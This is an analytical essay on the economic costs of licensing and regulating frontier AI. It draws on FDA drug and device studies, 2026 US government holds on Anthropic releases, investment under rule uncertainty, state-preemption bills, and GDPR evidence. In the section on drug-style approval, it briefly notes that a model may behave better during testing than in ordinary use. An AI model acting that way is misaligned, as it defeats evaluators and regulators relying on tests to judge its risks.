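Peltzman's result is also an imperfect guide to AI licensing. American drug companies already had to satisfy the FDA that their drugs were safe before 1962, so his before-and-after comparison measures the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and closer control of trials. Regulators licensing frontier models would presumably check whether a model was dangerous and leave customers to judge its quality. The 1973 article also doesn't estimate the law's effects on safety. Seidman reports that Peltzman tried to estimate them elsewhere and thought the safest conclusion was that the amendments had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor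 blocked any extraordinary advance in treatment.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a newer study, examines what happens when a regulator relaxes its requirements. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence, while Class II devices usually need only a review showing that they are substantially equivalent to something already on sale. For Class I devices, the manufacturer generally just registers its facility. The study cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, which estimated that the FDA process cost an average of $75 million for Class III devices and $24 million for Class II devices. The firms also estimated that the process delayed sales of Class II devices by ten months.

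Waiting can be particularly expensive for the first product of its kind. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* summarises research by Ariel Stern, who found that the delay for a pioneering device takes up 16% to 21% of the time its maker can expect to sell it without competition. She estimates that the delay costs upward of 7% of the product's lifetime revenue. A frontier model may have only a few months before a competitor matches it, so the same delay could take up a larger share of its lead.

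Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not move, before and after each change. He used several comparison groups and found no sign that the two sets had followed different trends beforehand. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140% and more than 300%, depending on the comparison, from a low base of eight patents and one submission a year for each type. Other inventors also cited the later patents more often. Entry by firms new to the FDA rose by 600% from 0.1 firms a year, or roughly one extra firm every 20 months.

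The timing suggests that approval had been holding back finished products as well as discouraging research. Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. Rogers thinks some of the early submissions were for products that firms had already developed but not brought to market because approval cost too much. The largest increases came from firms with the least experience of FDA reviews.

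Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on invention. Patents rose by 62% in two of the comparisons, but the result was not statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. Prices of procedures using the devices fell by 32%, an estimate based on the 15 device types he could link to insurance claims.

The safety findings are surprising and differ between the two kinds of move. After devices went from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious harm, though his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations large enough to matter. Only 12 device types made this move. Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, discusses the research in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* and describes the results on harm as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. They do not establish that lighter review was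 safe. After devices went from Class II to Class I, however, hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would have expected.

Rogers attributes much of that improvement to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence against injured patients, and they lost it when their devices left Class II. Safety improved most at large firms, which have assets that a court can take. A later round of deregulation supports this explanation, because the devices involved had no such defence to lose and their safety did not improve. If this explanation is right, safety improved because legal liability replaced approval, and removing approval alone might not have the same result.

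Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II tends to improve safety only when that type has existed for more than about 30 years, by which time doctors and engineers know how it fails. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is 63 years. Frontier models are far newer, although years may be a poor measure of experience with a product that millions of people start using in its first week. The FDA also chose to reclassify devices that it already thought were lower risk. The study therefore gives a good reason to relax a licence as evidence accumulates, but a much weaker reason to skip review of a new product. Relaxing a licence may also be slow. The FDA took nearly a decade to move one group of contact lenses to a less strictly regulated class.

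### Why drug-style approval fits frontier models badly

The molecule in a drug stays the same after a regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a frontier model is much less stable, because developers and their customers can retrain it, connect it to other software or give it new tools, and any of these may change what it can do. Requiring a new approval after every change would cause constant delay, but a regulator that approved only the original model could miss the version people use.

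Testing is a more serious problem. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can hurt someone, so they can look for liver damage, for example, in a large trial and estimate how often it happens. Nobody can run a comparable trial of a new AI model's effects on society, because there is only one society. Testers can try to make the model misbehave, but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval.

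Weak tests lead regulators to approve more dangerous models and hold back more safe ones. Suppose that two of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches one of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones. The regulator would hold back about ten safe models to stop one dangerous model, and would approve the other dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the blocked dangerous model would have done. A better test would improve the result far more than a faster review would.

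Enforcement is the other main obstacle they identify, partly because a company could train a model in a country with looser rules. Still, some features of the industry would help a regulator. Training a frontier model takes so much computation in large data centres that few developers can afford it, and the companies that supply the computation may notice. Competition between countries also does not always weaken rules. European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation but moved towards the American standard.

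Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. They point out that American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from the market, and that scientists developed better trials over the following decades. AI regulators could likewise start by requiring developers to register models and report test results and incidents, while researchers work towards shared ways of testing. Several current state laws resemble parts of this first stage. A later licence could use tests that had already been tried, and regulators could more easily say in advance what a developer had to show.

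Regulators can also act after release, by requiring follow-up studies or withdrawing a product. This avoids the initial wait, but companies have less reason to finish the studies quickly once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that, under a gradual approach, the worst accident might happen while regulators are still learning.

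### Releases that governments have held up

The United States has no licensing law for frontier models, but its government intervened in releases twice in 2026. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials seem to have worried that the model might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both the government and more customers.

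Anthropic could in theory have refused, since the White House had no specific legal authority to block the release and no stated threshold for doing so. The White House's leverage was the company's wish to avoid a worse relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A licensing law has to specify which models need permission, who decides and on what grounds, whereas an informal request can apply to any model that worries an official and leaves the decision with whoever holds office. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, but in this case the extra power went to the White House.

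The cost of the Mythos request is difficult to estimate. Transformer gives no date on which Anthropic would otherwise have expanded access, so the length of the delay is unknown and cannot be multiplied by a monthly value. The company was already limiting who could use the model, so the request may have prolonged the restriction but did not create it. A shortage of computing capacity might have kept many customers waiting anyway. Developers have also voluntarily paused work after safety incidents.

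Government action clearly caused the second interruption. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, the department reportedly told the company to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic could not do that and keep the models running, if only because many of the people working on them were not citizens, so the order effectively required it to switch the models off.

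After negotiations, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, which has more safety restrictions. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners who accepted stricter terms. The column does not say how long Fable 5 was unavailable. On the illustrative figures above, each week without it would cost about $230 million if users had no alternative, and about $46 million if they could go back to a model worth 80% as much. Access to Mythos 5 should be compared with what Anthropic would have allowed on its own, which may also have been narrow.

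The column suggests that the order may have come from real concern about security or from a desire to pressure a company that had angered the administration by trying to limit the Pentagon's use of its technology. The delay harms users equally in either case, but they can gain safety in return only if the motive is security. A published standard would help outsiders tell the two motives apart and would reduce unpredictability, which is itself a burden on developers.

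China's 2023 measures set a standing requirement for a security assessment and algorithm filing, rather than relying on occasional orders. The time between announcing a service and opening it doesn't measure the wait this requirement causes, because the provider might have spent part of that time fixing faults or finding enough chips. Estimating the wait would require knowing when the provider filed, when the authorities let it proceed, and when the service would have been ready anyway. Even a good estimate would be of little use for predicting the delay from testing for catastrophic risk, because the Chinese requirement is about public influence.

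Chinese rules may become more restrictive for other reasons. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Ministry has met technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models, and that legal scholars have discussed a law that would let the government keep frontier systems inside the country or withhold them from the public. If China delays its own releases, that would weaken the argument, often made by American critics of licensing, that a delay at home lets China catch up. Export limits alone, though, would not slow a Chinese company's research.

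Late launches in the European Union are even harder to interpret. The AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval, so a company that launches late has chosen to, perhaps because its lawyers wanted more time. Suppose a product reaches American users in March and EU users in July. The delay could be due to the AI Act, privacy law, competition law, translation or a shortage of computing capacity, so blaming AI regulation for all four months would repeat Peltzman's mistake. If users in Britain and Switzerland also got the product in March, EU law would be a more likely cause, but it would still be unclear which law.

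## How uncertainty about the rules affects investment

A company may also put off a project that no regulator is holding up, because it doesn't know what the rules will be when the project is finished. Economists call this freedom to delay the "option to wait". Ben Bernanke wrote about it in the early 1980s, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory of investment around it in the 1990s. The option is valuable when a company can't recover the money it spends and expects to learn something important soon.

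### The option to wait

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a new AI service. The service will return 150 if the government adopts light rules and 60 if it adopts strict ones, and the two are equally likely. The average return is 105, so investing now is worth 5.

The company could instead wait a year to see which rules the government chooses. Under light rules it would invest and gain 50, and under strict rules it would keep its money. An even chance of gaining 50 is worth 25 next year, or 22.7 today at a 10% discount rate. The company therefore waits, even though investing now would make money on average.

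Now suppose the government announces a moderate rule under which the service will certainly return 105. The average return is the same as before, but the company would learn nothing by waiting. It would only delay its gain of 5 by a year, so it invests at once.

| What the company knows | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return will be 150 or 60, at even odds | 5 | 22.7 | Wait |
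| Return will be 150 | 50 | 45.5 | Invest now |
| Return will be 105 | 5 | 4.5 | Invest now |
| Return will be 60 | −40 | 0 | Never invest |

The uncertain case could easily be a country with no AI law, if companies think a strict one may be coming. A clear rule can then produce more investment than no rule, but only if it is lenient enough. A clear rule that cut the return to 60 would stop the investment permanently, whereas under uncertainty there is still an even chance that it goes ahead a year late.

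The company would prefer the uncertainty to the moderate rule, because its opportunity is worth 22.7 under uncertainty and 5 under the rule. It could sensibly lobby against a rule that would make it invest sooner. The losses from the delay fall on people who would have used the service in the meantime.

Competition can reverse this result. If waiting a year would lose the company so many customers to rivals that its return under light rules fell below 111, waiting would be worth less than 5 and the company would invest immediately. Frontier developers may be in this position. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on computation in 2026 while legislators were still debating the rules, although we don't know what it would have spent if the rules had been settled.

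Waiting is also less attractive if the company can get its money back. A developer that buys chips can use them for another model or rent them out. In the example, though, investing now is the better choice only if the company could recover more than 95 of its 100 under strict rules.

Uncertainty about the rules seems more likely to deter small firms from investing. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes the discouraging effect of uncertainty, especially on smaller firms, as one of the clearest and most consistent findings about regulation. It also suggests that uncertainty may partly explain why some companies turned from radical to incremental innovation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A study that looked only at total spending would miss this shift, because these companies are still investing.

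### Devices that reached the regulator first

The effect of uncertainty is hard to measure because strict rules and unclear rules often arrive together. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, separated the effects of strictness and uncertainty by comparing the first medical device of each kind with later ones. All of them bore the ordinary cost of FDA approval, but the first usually arrived before the agency had worked out what evidence it wanted.

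Pioneer devices waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the devices that followed them. The data cover devices that entered the market between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Stern puts the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The summary from Smith School of Business instead expressed it as a share of lifetime revenue.

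Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the time needed to understand new technology probably does not explain much of the extra wait. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* recounts her example of a defibrillator that was approved slowly even though it used familiar technology. The device needed a new product code, the label the FDA uses to group similar devices.

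Written guidance from the FDA greatly shortened approval times for medical devices. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* reports that the FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a small tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine, in 2002 but did not publish its criteria until 2008. By then it had received applications for five different stents and cleared four of them. Across nine types of device, including pacemakers and heart valves, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance.

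This is good evidence that a regulator can shorten the wait by writing down what it requires, without requiring less. However, nine device types is a small sample. Some of the improvement may also have come from experience, since the FDA would tend to write guidance once its staff understood a device. The study measures how long applications took, so it leaves out products that companies never tried to develop. Stern did find that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Unclear criteria may have put them off, but they may also have had less money for original research.

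Stent makers could still use guidance that arrived six years late, but AI developers would have replaced their models several times by then. An AI regulator would therefore have to publish its criteria much faster and revise them often, and those revisions would also create some uncertainty. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that guidance act as a safe harbour. A company that followed it would know it had complied, but could still choose another way to meet the rule. CERRE also wants regulators to answer companies' questions before new products reach the market.

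### Not knowing who is covered

A developer first has to know whether a law applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an unclear definition leads some companies to do more than the law requires, while others mistakenly do too little and face penalties. The public also gets weaker protection and bears the burden of more lawsuits over what the law covers.

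A developer planning to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have been exempt under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which used an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The same model would face the EU AI Act's stricter duties, because the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Under a May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, the developer could not have been sure whether the model was covered. That version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

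The California test would have created the problem in the worked example. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it can only guess at the model's performance until it has paid for the training. If it guessed wrong, it would learn what its legal duties were only after spending the money.

A compute threshold is predictable, but it goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less computation. Legislators can let an agency update the number, though companies then have to predict what the agency will do. The final version of SB 1047 limited this risk. Starting in 2027, an agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill set a minimum training cost of $100 million that only the legislature could alter. A company training a model from scratch for less than that could have been confident that the law would not apply.

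Even a company that knows it is covered may not know how to comply. Because the FRONTIER Act tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a developer has little idea what an outside verifier will accept. Guidance with worked examples would probably help more than a more exact threshold.

### Rules that differ, move or may not survive

Industry groups often count state bills to show how confusing American AI law has become. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. These totals are a poor measure of the confusion facing frontier developers, because the bills cover AI of every kind and only three states have adopted the main template for frontier AI legislation.

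Differences between state laws do not always create uncertainty. A company can meet the incident-reporting deadlines of both California and Illinois by always reporting within 72 hours, the shorter of the two. This costs more than following California's rule alone, but the company knows what to do. Contradictory laws are a bigger problem. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Contradictions of this kind are harder to find in frontier safety rules.

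Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws. He may be right, but a company that is able to comply can still delay a product while its lawyers work out how. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear those costs, and a survey of worries cannot show how many projects businesses have cancelled.

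Companies also have to guess which laws will last. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The state made the change before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law dropped many testing and safety requirements. A company that had prepared early for those requirements would have wasted some of its money.

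The European Union has also changed its timetable for regulating high-risk AI systems, such as software used to screen job applicants. Its Digital Omnibus on AI moved the AI Act's duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties were due to begin. They are separate from the duties already in force for general-purpose models. The delay saves money for companies that were not ready, but those that prepared on time gained nothing from it and may wait next time to see whether the EU moves the date again.

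Federal officials have tried to block state AI laws without an act of Congress, which has made the future of those laws less certain. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, companies can't safely ignore state laws or count on them to survive.

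The White House has also intervened against a bill still in a state legislature. Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Utah Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

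Improvised federal action can affect finished models too, as Anthropic learned from the export-control order of June 2026. Congress may eventually write such powers into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want to let the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have, so a developer planning a 2027 release could not tell how strict the test would be or how long it would take.

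### The $600 billion estimate

A federal law that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws could remove some of this uncertainty. CCIA claims that this would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The total consists of $39 billion from lower prices charged by federal contractors and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

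For the contractors, CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years. It says that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average, and assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. It multiplies the two percentages to get a productivity gain of 3%, which would save $39 billion if contractors passed all of it on. This calculation is correct only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If half already use it, a 20% increase in their number adds only 10% of the workforce, which halves the saving.

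The tax estimate has a much more serious flaw because it credits preemption with all the tax revenue expected from AI's effect on the economy. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, estimates that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. CCIA converts this into about $660 billion of extra output in 2035, does the same for earlier years, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the total.

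That would be correct only if AI would add nothing to the economy without preemption, which Arnon does not claim. He multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the savings it brings and the rate at which firms adopt it, without accounting for state law. His very preliminary estimate is that all of AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the decade. CCIA's tax figure for preemption alone is larger, although it measures revenue rather than deficits.

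CCIA's own assumption about contractors would produce a far smaller estimate. If preemption raised AI's economic contribution by 20%, and Arnon's projection already included that increase, preemption would account for one-sixth of the projected gain. The resulting tax revenue would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. With a 2% increase, it would be about $11 billion. CCIA gives reasons to expect some effect, such as slower launches and higher insurance premiums, but it does not measure how much state laws reduce adoption, and the revenue estimate depends almost entirely on that.

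The timing also makes the total somewhat too high. CCIA increases the gain by 0.15% of GDP every year from 2026, while Arnon expects a slow start, with AI adding 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027 and 0.18 points in 2030.

CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), written by the same economist six months earlier, estimated a maximum of $269 billion. It assumed a larger productivity gain for contractors than the later version did, and so a larger saving, $65 billion. But it held AI's contribution to GDP constant at $120 billion a year, while the later version let it grow. The tax estimate rose from $204 billion to $561 billion mainly because of this change.

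Neither version subtracts the cost of any harm that state laws prevent or of any federal rules that replace them. The estimates also cover state AI laws in general, while the main House bill would displace only a narrow set of them. State laws may well slow some uses of AI, but the $600 billion figure cannot be used to estimate how much.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress does pass a law, it has to decide whether states may add stricter rules. A federal ceiling would prevent them from doing so, while a federal floor would override only weaker state laws.

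Congress has moved away from the broadest proposals to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

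*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack state laws. Public Citizen called the proposal disastrous in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

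The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, supported the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

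On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that would replace this ceiling with a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had still not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her party will control both chambers from January.

Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, Schruers said industry wants a consistent standard it can follow in all 50 states, and that preemption is not a goal in itself. He argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep their power over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in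 AI". Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

The main weakness of a federal floor for investment is that stricter rules remain possible, which makes companies wait. In the earlier example, if a federal floor left the service with a return of 105 but a state might cut this to 60 within a year, the company would invest at once only if it thought the chance of the cut was below about 1%. If the federal rule left a return of 130, that threshold would rise to about 6%. These figures exaggerate the danger from any one state, because a company could withdraw from a small state and keep most of its revenue, although leaving California would be much harder.

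A floor would also produce disputes about which laws survive. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than the federal law. A court would probably have to decide whether the state law was more protective, and companies might have to follow both laws in the meantime. Butler's proposal would reduce these disputes, because states would have less reason to add to a strong federal law, but it would impose the strictest state's costs on every developer.

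A ceiling that expires has a different weakness. A three-year freeze might stop legislators from responding to a new danger for too long, yet still end too soon for a company building a data centre that will run for ten years. Preemption without a federal standard would also leave companies guessing what Congress might do later, particularly after a serious accident. An essay on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, argues that the real alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal law.

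None of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. If a company in the original example thought there was only a 50% chance each year that legislators would settle the rules, waiting would still be worth 20.8, and its average wait would grow from one year to two.

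## Why fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms

Even a clear and permanent rule can favour large companies, because part of the cost of complying is the same for firms of every size. A firm with ten customers and a firm with ten million both need a lawyer to read the law. Other costs, such as answering customers' requests, grow with the business.

Suppose a rule costs a firm a fixed amount F plus a fraction v of its revenue R. The firm pays F + vR in total, so the cost as a share of its revenue is:

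(F + vR) / R = F/R + v

The variable cost as a share of revenue, v, is the same for every firm, but the fixed cost as a share of revenue, F/R, shrinks as revenue grows. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical rule with a fixed cost of $200,000 and a variable cost of 0.5% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Variable cost | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | $5,000 | $205,000 | 20.5% |
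| $10 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | $200,000 | $5 million | $5.2 million | 0.52% |

The largest firm pays about 25 times as much money as the smallest, but only about a fortieth as much relative to its revenue.

This can stop small firms from entering a market. A firm that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs needs revenue of at least F/(0.10 − v), or about $2.1 million, to break even under this rule. A founder who expects to sell less than that has no financial reason to start. Doubling the fixed cost would double the minimum to $4.2 million.

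The market also becomes more concentrated in the largest firms. Suppose one firm has 60% of sales and four others have 10% each. If two of the small firms close and their customers spread across the remaining firms in proportion to size, the largest firm's share rises to 75%. How much innovation is lost depends on what the firms that closed would have made.

The best evidence on these effects comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies of every size, anywhere in the world, that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They must protect that data, limit how much they collect, and let people see, correct and erase it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global annual revenue, whichever is larger. For a company with €5 million in annual revenue, the maximum is therefore four times its revenue.

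### Apps that disappeared and apps that never arrived

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number of available apps fell by about a third that year, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2% after GDPR took effect.

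The apps that left were mostly unpopular, together averaging 3.3% of total usage, so users lost little. The missing new apps could matter more, because developers often can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they could predict success perfectly, higher costs would deter only the failures, but if success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits.

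The results were closer to what pure luck would produce. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. To estimate the loss of consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay), Janßen and colleagues put these patterns into a model of how people choose apps. In the long run, once all the apps on offer come from the smaller generations, they estimate a loss of 32% if success is unpredictable and 17.5% if developers can partly predict it. If apps were much closer substitutes than they estimate, the loss with unpredictable success would be about 13%.

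The paper also compares the loss of consumer surplus with the gain in privacy. It puts the loss at $28.74 per user per year, and the value of apps asking for fewer sensitive permissions at $1.13 to $11.25. But its authors say they have little confidence in the dollar value of the surplus, and their alternative estimate, which assumes that an app's success is partly predictable, would reduce the loss to about $16. The privacy figure also leaves out benefits that users don't notice, such as safer storage of their data. Not every lost app is a loss to society, because building an app costs money and it may only take users from another. The authors calculate that the store had too many apps before the GDPR if the true consumer surplus was less than 28% of their estimate.

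A bigger problem is that the study has no control group. Among apps from EU developers, 42.1% left in the year after the GDPR took effect, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. The authors think this shows that the law also affected developers outside the EU. But a change affecting all of Google's store would produce the same pattern, and researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point to one. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical requirements for apps, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated ones. The number of apps dropped by 116,654 in a single day in late March, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store had no similar drop.

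Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not. This fits the GDPR explanation, but Google was also removing apps that used such data without a privacy policy. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch one. The GDPR clearly caused some apps to be removed, but probably not a third of the store.

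The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, since Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals also fell by half on Apple's store. The decline began before May 2018 on both stores. Developers may have been preparing for the law, but a maturing market could produce the same pattern.

### Start-ups that raised less money

Studies of venture capital have a better comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, measured how investment in EU start-ups changed after May 2018 and subtracted the change in the United States over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a boom or slump that hits both places equally. Relative to the United States, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6% and the money raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The effects were strongest for companies up to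 three years old.

Those data ended in September 2018, four months after the law took effect. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found a larger relative fall of 26.1% in monthly deals. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. The effects were largest in the first six months, but some lasted into 2019. The published version of the earlier paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects after the EU adopted the law in 2016, so investors seem to have reacted mainly when companies had to comply.

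Foreign investors pulled back most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that deals in EU start-ups led by US investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in US start-ups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, a change that was not statistically significant. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by an EU investor. This suggests that they pulled back partly because it was hard to judge a foreign company's compliance from a distance, which a local partner could help with.

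The comparison with the United States may exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor who would have funded a company in Berlin funds one in Boston instead, the EU loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. The 2021 article found a similarly large fall when comparing the EU with countries other than the United States, which makes this less worrying, although some money could have moved to those countries too. None of these studies shows what the unfunded companies would have made. Some of those companies might have depended on uses of personal data that the law was meant to stop.

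### Websites that kept their largest suppliers

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to. One week after the GDPR took effect, these connections had fallen 15% and concentration among suppliers had risen 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

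The GDPR is a convincing explanation for the initial fall, since three-quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline. But both changes had disappeared across the market as a whole by the end of 2018. They lasted longer in advertising, where concentration initially rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

It isn't clear why the effect faded. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to bring suppliers back. The use of these suppliers had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, so they couldn't show how much it would have grown without the law. They also didn't observe prices, so they couldn't tell whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more.

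Fixed compliance costs do not fully explain this result. A small supplier could lose business even if it could afford to comply, because website owners worried about fines might trust Google's lawyers more than those of a company they barely knew. Concentration rose whether or not website owners asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the owners' own choices were responsible.

### Why medium-sized firms spend the most

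In American data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if only fixed costs mattered. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used records of workers' occupations and tasks to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent complying with regulation of all kinds. The average share was between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014, and the total reached $239 billion in 2014.

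According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, medium-sized firms, with around 500 employees, spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. Their share was 47% higher than small firms' and 18% higher than large firms', which implies that large firms spent a share about 25% higher than small firms did.

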